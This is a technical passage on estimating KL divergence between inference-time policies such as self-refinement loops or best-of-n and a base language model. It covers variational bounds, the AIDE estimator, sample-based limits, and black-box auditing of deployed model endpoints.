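If the operator picks one of four instructions at random for each request, the engineer can compute the response's probability given each instruction and average the four probabilities. Suppose the log-probabilities are −212, −225, −230 and −240. The log of the average probability is −213.4, which is almost exactly −212 − log 4, because the other three terms are negligible. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would give −226.75, which is wrong.

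The number of terms in the sum grows quickly when the prompt includes randomly chosen examples. Drawing four examples from a pool of 50 and showing them in random order gives about 5.5 million possible prompts. With free-text drafts, the sum has a term for every possible combination of draft and critique, so it can only be estimated.

If the operator draws the instruction once and keeps it for every request, the policy has a fixed prompt, and a single score is correct.

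### Scoring a response with its own trace

A common mistake is to compute log π(y|x, z) − log π0(y|x) using the trace that produced the response. The program has just generated y after z, so this log-probability is already in its logs. We can split the result into two parts:

[log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)] + [log π(y|x, z) − log π(y|x)]

The first part is the correct log-ratio. The second has a positive average whenever the response depends on the trace, and that average is the mutual information I(y; z) between them. The mean of the mistaken score is therefore

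KL(π||π0) + I(y; z)

In the first section's example, two drafts are equally likely. One leads to answer A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the policy otherwise gives answer B. If the base model gives each answer with probability 0.5, the policy's divergence is zero, because it also returns A half the time. The mistaken score is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 with probability 0.9 and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 with probability 0.1, which averages 0.368 nats.

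Here each response is sampled from the distribution that scores it, and that distribution changes with the trace. The mean is therefore the average divergence of the policies we would get by fixing each trace. The earlier result that a wrong scorer lowers the mean, from the section on negative estimates, does not apply because it assumed the same scoring distribution for every response.

With four equally likely instructions, the error is at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, but with free-text drafts it can be far larger than the divergence. Suppose the final responses have an entropy of 200 nats, but only 15 nats once the draft and critique are known, because the revision copies most of the draft. The mutual information is then 185 nats, and the estimate is too high by that amount. Because the error is upward, the engineer cannot detect it by looking for a negative estimate.

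### A lower and an upper estimate

The same sum arises in variational inference, which approximates an intractable distribution by a simpler one with a small KL divergence from it. Yin and Zhou (2018), in *Semi-Implicit Variational Inference*, build the approximating distribution by drawing a hidden variable from any process they can sample, then drawing the output from a distribution with a known formula. A self-refinement loop has this structure, with the trace as the hidden variable. *A Kernel Approach for Semi-implicit Variational Inference* (2026) still describes the overall density of such a distribution as generally intractable.

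Yin and Zhou derive bounds on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which equals a constant minus the KL divergence. A lower bound on the ELBO therefore gives an upper bound on the divergence, and an upper bound on the ELBO gives a lower bound on the divergence.

To get the lower estimate of the divergence, the engineer runs the draft and critique steps K more times for the same prompt, without using y, and computes

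log [(1/K) Σ π(y|x, z_k)] − log π0(y|x), with k running from 1 to K

The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate of π(y|x). Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected logarithm of this average is at most log π(y|x). The KL estimate is therefore too low on average, and it can be negative.

The upper estimate also includes the generating trace, z₀:

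log [(1/(K+1)) Σ π(y|x, z_k)] − log π0(y|x), with k running from 0 to K

With K = 0, this estimator is the mistaken score. Yin and Zhou showed that the estimator overestimates the divergence for K = 0 and converges to the right value as K grows. Molchanov, Kharitonov and colleagues proved in *Doubly Semi-Implicit Variational Inference* (2018) that it overestimates the divergence for every K and that its mean never rises as K increases.

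To see why, suppose we draw all K + 1 traces first and then pick one at random to produce the response. Given the traces, the response comes from an equal mixture of the K + 1 distributions π(y|x, z_k), and the upper estimate scores it with the same mixture. The estimate's mean is therefore the average KL divergence of such mixtures from the base model. Because KL divergence is convex, this average is at least the divergence of π, which is the average of the mixtures.

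In the example with two drafts, where the true divergence is zero, the two estimates have these means:

| Fresh traces | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.368 |
| 1 | −0.511 | 0.184 |
| 3 | −0.155 | 0.087 |
| 9 | −0.040 | 0.033 |
| 99 | −0.003 | 0.003 |

The engineer can sometimes reuse recorded traces instead of generating fresh ones. If the system has recorded 100 responses to the same prompt with their traces, the other 99 traces serve as fresh ones for each response. Both estimates then take 9,900 additional scoring passes and no new drafts. Because the 100 results share traces, they are not independent, and a standard error that assumes independence can be too small.

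Yin and Zhou also warn against optimising the version with K = 0, because its optimum puts all the probability on a single value of the hidden variable. Similarly, an operator who tunes a self-refinement loop to keep the mistaken score low could end up with drafts that are all alike, because making the drafts alike removes the mutual information without bringing the responses closer to the base model.

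### When the base model also has hidden text

If the base model reasons before it answers, π0(y|x) is also a sum over traces. Molchanov and colleagues treat this case, where both distributions are semi-implicit. For an upper estimate of the divergence, they estimate the policy's likelihood by averaging over the generating trace and fresh traces, and the base model's likelihood by averaging over fresh traces only. Jensen's inequality makes the estimate of log π0(y|x) too low on average, so subtracting it raises the divergence estimate.

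An estimate of the KL divergence that is too low on average would need an estimate of log π0(y|x) that is too high on average. The same method cannot provide one, because it needs the base-model trace that produced y, but y came from the policy. Molchanov and colleagues instead train a function on samples from both distributions.

### Why the gap can close slowly

When the response depends only weakly on its trace, both errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/K. Yin and Zhou say that the difference between their two bounds shrinks quickly as K increases. They also note that if one term dominates the average, it is most likely the one for the generating trace. One term usually does dominate when a revision copies much of its draft, because the same text is extremely unlikely after an unrelated draft.

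A simple inequality shows how slowly the upper estimate then falls. The sum inside the logarithm is at least π(y|x, z₀), so the upper estimate is at least the mistaken score minus log(K + 1). Its mean is therefore at least

KL(π||π0) + I(y; z) − log(K + 1)

Bringing the error close to zero takes about exp(I) traces. With a mutual information of 185 nats, that is around 10⁸⁰.

Suppose a response has a log-probability of −205 under the base model and −200 under the policy, so the true log-ratio is 5. Given the draft and critique that produced it, its log-probability is −15, and given each of 999 fresh traces, it is about −230. The lower estimate is then −25 nats and the upper estimate is 183. Both are valid on average, but together they give almost no information about the divergence. An engineer can recognise this situation by doubling the number of traces, which lowers the upper estimate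 by about log 2, or 0.69 nats, each time.

The bracket is therefore most useful for randomised prompts and for hidden text that has a limited effect on the response, such as a short plan. For example, if the trace determines only which of 20 outlines the response follows, the mutual information is at most log 20, or 3.0 nats, and a few hundred fresh traces can be enough.

### Loops that often keep the draft

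Some loops return the draft unchanged if the critique lists no faults. The last step then copies the draft, so π(y|x, z) is 1 for a trace z that contains y as the approved draft. The mistaken score is therefore −log π0(y|x), which is 205 nats in the example. A fresh trace with a different approved draft contributes zero to the average.

The engineer can avoid this by treating approved and revised responses separately. Suppose the base model writes the first draft, and let w be the probability that the critique approves it. The approved drafts follow the distribution of a filter with random acceptance, whose divergence from the base model is at most log(1/w). Let ρ be the distribution of the remaining responses, those that the loop revised. Convexity then gives

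KL(π||π0) ≤ w log(1/w) + (1 − w) KL(ρ||π0)

With w = 0.9, the first term is 0.095 nats. If the revised responses average 190 nats when scored with their own traces, the second term is at most 19 nats. The bound is then 19.1 nats, which is still high but less than a tenth of 205 nats.

### Proposing traces for a given response

Fresh traces are inefficient because the engineer draws them without looking at the response. *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) instead uses a proposal distribution τ(z|x, y), which generates traces that could plausibly have led to y. Each trace then gets the weight

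π(z|x) π(y|x, z) / τ(z|x, y)

The mean of this weight over proposed traces is π(y|x), as long as τ can produce every trace that could have led to y. The weights replace π(y|x, z) in both formulas. As before, the proposed traces alone give a lower bound on the log-probability on average, and adding the original trace gives an upper bound. The paper proves that the upper bound never increases as the number of proposed traces grows, and that it converges to the true log-probability.

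The ideal proposal is the distribution of traces given the response, π(z|x, y). In the two-draft example, the ideal proposal for answer A draws the first draft with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The weights are then 0.5 × 0.9/0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1/0.1. Both equal 0.5, which is π(A|x), so a single trace gives the exact likelihood.

For a self-refinement loop, the engineer could show a language model the question and the final response, ask it for a draft and critique that might have preceded the response, and record the probability of its output. The error depends on how accurate these proposals are. By the identity behind Lawson and colleagues' bounds, the shortfall with one proposed trace is KL(τ||π(z|x, y)). The excess in the upper estimate with only the original trace is the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π(z|x, y)||τ). If the draft and critique total 600 tokens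 and this divergence is 0.05 nats per token, the excess is 30 nats, which is much less than 185 but still larger than many of the divergences that operators want to measure.

The weights also require π(z|x), the probability of the trace. The engineer can compute it if a language model sampled the draft and critique token by token, but it may be unknown if the trace contains web search results. *A Kernel Approach for Semi-implicit Variational Inference* similarly distinguishes hierarchical methods, which typically need an explicit distribution for the hidden variable and often a reverse model, from semi-implicit methods, which need only samples of that variable.

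### AIDE

*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) combines these ideas in an algorithm that compares two samplers, the auxiliary inference divergence estimator. They designed it for statistical inference, to measure how far the output of a fast approximate sampler is from that of a trusted one. The auxiliary variables are the random choices a sampler makes while producing its output, and a complete record of them is its trace.

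For each sampler, AIDE needs a second program that takes an output and proposes a trace that could have produced it, which Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka call meta-inference. The engineer must be able to compute, up to a constant factor, the joint probability of the trace and output divided by the probability of proposing that trace. If a sampler's output probability is known, its trace can be empty, and the ratio is that probability.

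With a self-refinement policy π and a base model π0 that answers directly, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a response y from π and keep its trace. Propose M − 1 more traces for y, and average the M weights to estimate π(y|x).
2. Subtract log π0(y|x) from the logarithm of this average. Repeat for many responses from π and take the mean.
3. Draw a response y′ from π0 and propose M traces for it. Average their weights to estimate π(y′|x). No original trace exists here, because the policy did not write y′.
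4. Subtract the logarithm of this average from log π0(y′|x). Repeat for many responses from π0 and take the mean.
5. Add the results of steps 2 and 4.

Step 2 gives the upper estimate of KL(π||π0). Step 4 subtracts a logarithm that is too low on average, so it overestimates KL(π0||π). The mean of the total is therefore at least the symmetric KL divergence, KL(π||π0) + KL(π0||π), although a single run can fall below it. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka prove that the mean never increases with M.

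For M = 1, the excess is the KL divergence between the proposals and the true distribution of traces given the response, measured in both directions and averaged over the responses from each sampler. In the two-draft example with fresh drafts as proposals, step 2 gives 0.368 nats and step 4 gives 0.511 nats, so AIDE's mean is 0.879 nats when the symmetric divergence is zero. With M = 10, the mean falls to 0.069 nats.

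### How well AIDE recovers traces

Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka tested AIDE on a regression problem where they could sample exactly from the correct distribution. Its bias was acceptable for sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of weighted samples through a series of steps. For Metropolis–Hastings, a Markov chain method, it overestimated the divergence so much that they do not consider it practical. Their proposal program runs the chain backwards from its output, which works only if the chain stays close to equilibrium throughout, but an ordinary chain starts far from equilibrium and moves towards it. A refinement loop that turns a poor draft into a good response may be just as hard to run backwards.

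Resampling from a pool is much easier to reverse. For importance sampling with resampling, AIDE's proposal program puts the output in a random position in the pool and fills the other positions with fresh samples. Soft best-of-n works the same way, and the weight is then N × π0(y|x) × λ, where λ is the normalised weight of the returned response. The first half of AIDE with M = 1 therefore averages log(Nλ) over returned candidates, which is the upper bound from the previous section. The excess of this bound stays below log N because the other candidates carry little information about the returned one, whereas in self-refinement a draft can determine almost all of the final text.

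### Policies that exclude responses

The symmetric divergence suits AIDE's purpose. In one test, an importance sampler missed one of two peaks in the correct distribution. The usual check, an estimate of the log marginal likelihood, suggested that the sampler had nearly converged, but AIDE detected the missing peak. The divergence from the correct distribution to the sampler's output penalises this error heavily, as a statistician would want.

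Inference-time policies often exclude responses on purpose. If a self-refinement loop ends with a filter, KL(π0||π) is infinite, and so is the symmetric divergence. AIDE returns infinity if a blocked response appears in step 3, because every proposed trace then has weight zero. Otherwise, it returns a finite estimate. If the filter blocks 1% of base-model responses, there is a 61% chance that 50 draws from the base model include no blocked response.

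The symmetric form can also be misleading when the policy can still produce every response the base model can. Suppose the base model refuses a request 20% of the time, and the loop makes every refusal less likely by 100 nats, leaving the relative probabilities of the other responses unchanged. Then KL(π||π0) is 0.22 nats and KL(π0||π) is 19.8 nats. Their sum, 20.0 nats, mostly measures how thoroughly the loop avoids refusals.

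AIDE uses both directions partly because each sampler's ratio may contain an unknown constant. These constants enter the two halves with opposite signs and cancel in the total. For language models the weights are usually complete probabilities, so they have no unknown constants to cancel. The proof bounds each half separately, so steps 1 and 2 alone give an upper estimate of KL(π||π0). Excluded responses cause no difficulty for this estimate, since π never returns them.

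### Comparing whole traces

If the base procedure also produces a trace, the divergence over pairs of trace and response is an upper bound on the divergence over responses, as noted in the first section. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (Hong, An and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound for masked diffusion models, which are language models that start from a row of masked positions and fill them in one at a time. The order affects the result, and the probability of a finished text is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences of partly filled texts that lead to it.

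Hong and colleagues train a small network to choose the next position and want to keep the distribution of finished texts close to that of a reference rule. They write the log-ratio of a whole sequence as the log-ratio of the finished text plus the log-ratio of the intermediate steps given that text. Averaged over sequences from the policy, the second term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The KL divergence between whole sequences is therefore an upper bound on the divergence between finished texts, and it exceeds that divergence by the average of the second term.

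Both procedures use the same network to fill in tokens, so the token probabilities cancel. This leaves only the probabilities of choosing each position, which the program already has.

The same cancellation helps when an operator changes one step of a refinement loop. Suppose two versions differ only in the critique instruction. Both use the same prompts for the draft and the final revision, so the log-ratio for the trace and response is the log-ratio of the critique tokens alone. If it averages 6 nats, the divergence between the final responses is at most 6 nats.

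Randomised prompts allow an even simpler comparison. If one policy chooses between the two drafts in the running case with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and another chooses each with probability 0.5, the divergence between their choices is 0.193 nats and the divergence between their answers is 0.120 nats. Computing the divergence between the choices requires no language model.

The bound fails if the base procedure cannot produce some of the policy's traces. Hong and colleagues encounter this problem when their reference rule always fills the position where the network is most confident. A learned policy that sometimes picks another position produces traces with zero probability under the rule, so the divergence between traces is infinite. The divergence between finished texts is still finite, because the network gives every token a positive probability, so the rule can produce any text. For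 this reference, they replace the KL penalty with a cross-entropy penalty, which they acknowledge has no theoretical justification. For a second reference rule, which picks at random among the K most confident positions, they restrict the learned policy to the same positions and keep the KL penalty.

If the base model answers directly, it has no trace to compare, but the engineer can add one by drawing a trace for each base-model response from some distribution τ(z|x, y). The divergence between the two models' distributions over trace-response pairs is then the upper estimate computed from the original trace alone. Choosing τ = π(z|x), which ignores the response, gives the mistaken score again.

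Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka measured statistical samplers, and Hong and colleagues trained policies for filling in masked text. Neither group measured the divergence of a loop in which a language model drafts, criticises and revises a response, so we cannot take a typical figure for self-refinement from these results.

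## What samples alone can show

A customer of a closed service cannot see the traces, candidate pools or draw counts that the earlier methods use. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), which proposes ways to detect undisclosed steering of deployed models, notes that many commercial endpoints return only sampled text. Suppose an outside auditor can sample many responses to the same prompt from both the service and the base model, but cannot compute likelihoods under either.

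### Training a classifier

The auditor labels the service's responses 1 and an equal number of base-model responses 0, and trains a classifier to predict the label. The best possible classifier gives a response y the probability

γ(y) = π(y|x) / [π(y|x) + π0(y|x)]

so its odds, γ/(1 − γ), equal π(y|x)/π0(y|x). In the running example, answer D has γ = 0.25/0.35 = 0.714 and odds of 2.5. *Approximate Bayesian Computation via Classification* (2021) estimates the KL divergence by averaging the log-odds over samples from the first distribution, here the service. This is k1 with the classifier in place of the two likelihoods. The auditor should train on some responses and average over others, because a classifier can memorise the ones it has seen.

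The odds are correct only if the classifier's probabilities are correct. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) describes classifiers as typically poorly calibrated. If an overconfident classifier doubles every log-odds in the running example, the KL estimate rises from 0.122 to 0.244 nats.

A classifier that is too simple instead makes the estimate too low. *CCMI* (Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan, 2019) compares pairs of strongly correlated normal variables with pairs of independent ones. A linear classifier cannot separate the two kinds of pair, so it returns 0.5 everywhere and the estimate is zero, although the true divergence is large. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the classifier missed the difference.

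### The Donsker–Varadhan bound

Mukherjee and colleagues put the log-odds into a formula that tolerates wrong odds. For any bounded function f of the response, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is

KL(π||π0) ≥ average of f over π − log(average of exp(f) over π0)

To prove it, let s be the distribution proportional to π0(y|x) exp(f(y)). The right side is the average of log s(y|x) − log π0(y|x) over responses from π. By the identity for a wrong scorer, this equals KL(π||π0) − KL(π||s), which is at most KL(π||π0). The two sides are equal when f is the log-ratio plus any constant.

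With the doubled log-odds, the right side is 0.244 − 0.264 = −0.020 nats. That is a valid lower bound, though a useless one.

The bound holds for exact averages, but the auditor has only samples, and rare responses can dominate the average of exp(f) over the base model. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that even when the ratio π/π0 is correct, its average over N base-model samples has a variance of at least (exp(KL) − 1)/N. At a divergence of 10 nats, it takes at least 22,000 samples to reduce the standard deviation to 1, which is as large as the true average.

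Suppose a service filters the base model's responses and accepts one in a million, so its divergence from the base model is 13.8 nats. The classifier recognises responses that pass, and f is 30 for those and 0 for the rest. There is a 99.9% chance that none of 1,000 base-model samples passes. The estimate is then 30 − log 1, or 30 nats, which is more than twice the true divergence. Setting f to 100 for passing responses would give 100 nats. Testing on new samples does not help, because the new base-model samples will almost certainly contain no passing response either.

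Estimators built on a lower bound can exceed the true value. *DEMI* (2020) reports gross overestimates for MINE, which trains a network to maximise the sample version of the bound, and for SMILE, Song and Ermon's variant with clipped ratios. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that their estimate is, with high probability, at most slightly above the true value. But they assume that both densities lie between two positive constants, which rules out any policy that gives some responses zero probability.

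Song and Ermon suggest ways to check an estimator without knowing the true value. Adapted to this case, their checks are that the estimate should be near zero when both batches of samples come from the base model, and should double when two independent responses are treated as one long response. None of the estimators they tried on images passed all the original checks.

### The log N limit

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on any method that reports a lower bound on KL(π||π0) and knows π0 only through N ≥ 2 independent samples, even if it knows π completely. If the reported bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every pair of distributions, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ it is no higher than log N.

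The argument compares the base model with a decoy:

1. The decoy answers like π0 with probability 1 − 1/N and like π with probability 1/N.
2. It therefore gives every response at least 1/N of the probability that π gives it, so KL(π||decoy) is at most log N.
3. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, all N draws from the decoy come from its π0 part. They then have the same distribution as N draws from the real base model.
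4. Since the method must also be right about the decoy, it reports more than log N on the decoy's samples with probability at most δ.
5. If it reported more than log N on real base-model samples with probability p, it would do so on the decoy's samples with probability at least p/4. Hence p is at most 4δ.

With 1,000 base-model samples, the auditor can certify at most about 6.9 nats. A million samples raise the limit to 13.8, and certifying 20 nats takes about 485 million. More responses from the service do not help, because the theorem holds even if the auditor knows π completely. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the limit for n samples from each distribution.

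The theorem limits what a method can guarantee. An estimate without a guarantee can exceed log N and may even be accurate.

### When the base likelihood is known

If the service hosts an open-weight model, the auditor can compute π0(y|x) for every response it returns. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes this kind of access: the reference model runs locally, while each paid call to the service returns one completion. The divergence then splits into two terms:

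KL(π||π0) = −Σ_y π(y|x) log π0(y|x) − H(π)

The KL divergence of a policy π from the base model π0 is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π0(y|x) over responses from π, minus the policy's entropy H(π). The cross-entropy is easy to estimate by scoring sampled responses with the base model and averaging their values of −log π0(y|x). If these values have a standard deviation of 30 nats, 1,000 responses give a standard error of 0.95 nats. As McAllester and Stratos point out, guaranteeing the estimate's accuracy for every policy also requires an upper bound on −log π0(y|x).

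The entropy is the difficult term, and a lower bound on the divergence requires an upper bound on it. Any model s with a computable likelihood provides one, because H(π) is at most the average of −log s(y|x) over responses from π. The average of log s(y|x) − log π0(y|x) over those responses is therefore a lower bound on the divergence. Because s and π0 both sum to 1 over responses, this bound requires no average over base-model samples, and the log N limit does not apply.

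For example, the auditor might suspect a hidden instruction and guess its wording. Let s be the distribution that generates each response from the base model either with or without the guessed instruction, each with probability one half. The log-ratio of s to π0 is then never below −log 2, and the auditor counts any value above 20 as 20. If all 1,000 new responses reach 20, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 19.2 nats on the KL divergence with 95% confidence. The bound holds even if the guess is wrong, provided the guess does not depend on the responses used for scoring.

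An upper bound on the divergence needs a lower bound on the entropy. McAllester and Stratos prove that, for N ≥ 50 responses and any k ≥ 2, a certified lower bound on entropy (one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ) is at most log(2kN²), with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. With N = 1,000 and k = 100, this limit is 19.1 nats. Their theorem covers bounds computed from how often responses repeat.

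The limit also applies to methods that read the responses and know π0. Suppose a service draws a list of N² responses from π once, then answers every request with a random entry. Over N requests, it is more likely than not to use no entry twice, and the responses then have the same distribution as N independent draws from π. But the list has an entropy of at most 2 log N, or 13.8 nats for 1,000 requests. If a method is right about every such list with probability at least 1 − δ, it can report an entropy above 13.8 nats for π with probability at most 2δ.

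If the service returns the base model's output unchanged, with a cross-entropy of 200 nats, the true divergence is zero. But the auditor cannot rule out that the service is sampling from a list of a million responses, which would make the divergence about 186 nats. With samples and the base likelihood, the auditor can therefore certify that a policy is far from the base model but, for long responses, not that it is close. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) likewise concludes that accurate estimation of KL divergence from samples is impossible in general.

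Short answers are easier. With only four possible answers, a few thousand responses determine their probabilities well enough to estimate the entropy directly.

### Assuming more about the policy

McAllester and Stratos recommend fitting a probability model to the samples and accepting that the result has no guarantee. If the base model's likelihood is also unknown, the auditor fits one model to the service and another to the base model, then averages the difference in their log-likelihoods over the service's responses. Errors in the fitted models can make this estimate too high or too low.

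They tested the approach on mutual information, which is the KL divergence of two variables' joint distribution from the product of their marginals. They used 128-dimensional normal variables and 128 samples per training step. The table gives their results in nats. Estimates from contrastive predictive coding (CPC) can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.85 here.

| True value | Donsker–Varadhan | CPC | Fitted models |
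|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The fitted models were normal distributions, the correct family, but logistic distributions did equally well. McAllester and Stratos tuned every method's settings against the true value, which gave all the methods an unrealistic advantage. On real text, they estimated 37.9 nats of mutual information between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, where the mutual information should be about zero, they estimated −1.8 nats.

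Other assumptions can also make estimation feasible. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) reports reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples in 500 dimensions when a few hidden variables explain the dependence. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) bounds how much an average can change between two distributions. Its error guarantees assume that the density ratio never exceeds a constant B, and the error grows in proportion to B. That assumption alone limits the KL divergence to at most log B.

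Knowing the procedure can justify such an assumption. If the operator truthfully says that the service selects one of n base-model samples, the density ratio is at most n and the divergence at most log n. The auditor could not have certified this upper bound from samples of long responses. If the operator discloses the hidden instruction, the auditor can compute the ratio exactly and average the log-ratios as usual. Both results depend on the disclosure being true and complete.

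### Comparing a coarse feature

An auditor who has only samples can still compare two policies on a simple feature of their responses, such as length, topic or reward band. The KL divergence between the two distributions of that feature is a lower bound on the KL divergence between the distributions of whole responses, by the data-processing inequality.

In the first section, grouping the running example's answers into {A, B} and {C, D} gave a divergence of 0.087 nats, compared with 0.122 for the full divergence. The missing 0.035 is the average divergence within the groups, which is 0.010 nats for {A, B} and 0.059 for {C, D}.

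Those figures come from exact probabilities. With samples, the auditor can take the lower end of a confidence interval for the policy's share of C and D and the upper end of one for the base model's share. If the observed shares happen to equal the true ones, 0.5 and 0.3, normal 95% intervals give these lower bounds:

| Responses from each | Certified lower bound (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000 |
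| 1,000 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.071 |

Using more groups loses less information but adds noise. When the second distribution is known, the usual estimate puts the observed shares into the KL formula. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) gives this estimate. With K groups and N responses, it is too high by about (K − 1)/(2N). For 20 topics and 200 responses, the estimate for an unchanged model would be about 0.05 nats instead of zero.

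A good grouping puts together responses that the procedure treats alike. For best-of-16 with long responses, the true divergence is 1.835 nats. If the auditor has the same reward model and divides the base model's rewards into ten equally likely bands, the divergence computed over the bands is 1.73 nats. Grouping by length could give a divergence near zero if reward is only weakly related to length.

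The classifier's score can also serve as the feature. Even a badly calibrated score can validly group responses if the auditor fixes the groups before looking at the test responses. Suppose a cutoff perfectly separates 1,000 new responses from the service from 1,000 new base-model responses. Exact confidence limits then put at least 99.6% of the policy's responses and at most 0.4% of the base model's above the cutoff. This certifies a KL divergence of at least 5.6 nats, which is still below the 6.9 nats that the theorem allows.

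Published audits mostly test whether two distributions differ, without estimating a KL divergence. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of psycholinguistic features. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, and tests whether responses from the same source agree more often than responses from different sources. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as reduced numerical precision and watermarking. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models. Gao and colleagues caution that a coarse feature can have the same distribution under two different models, so an endpoint that passes may still differ from the original weights.
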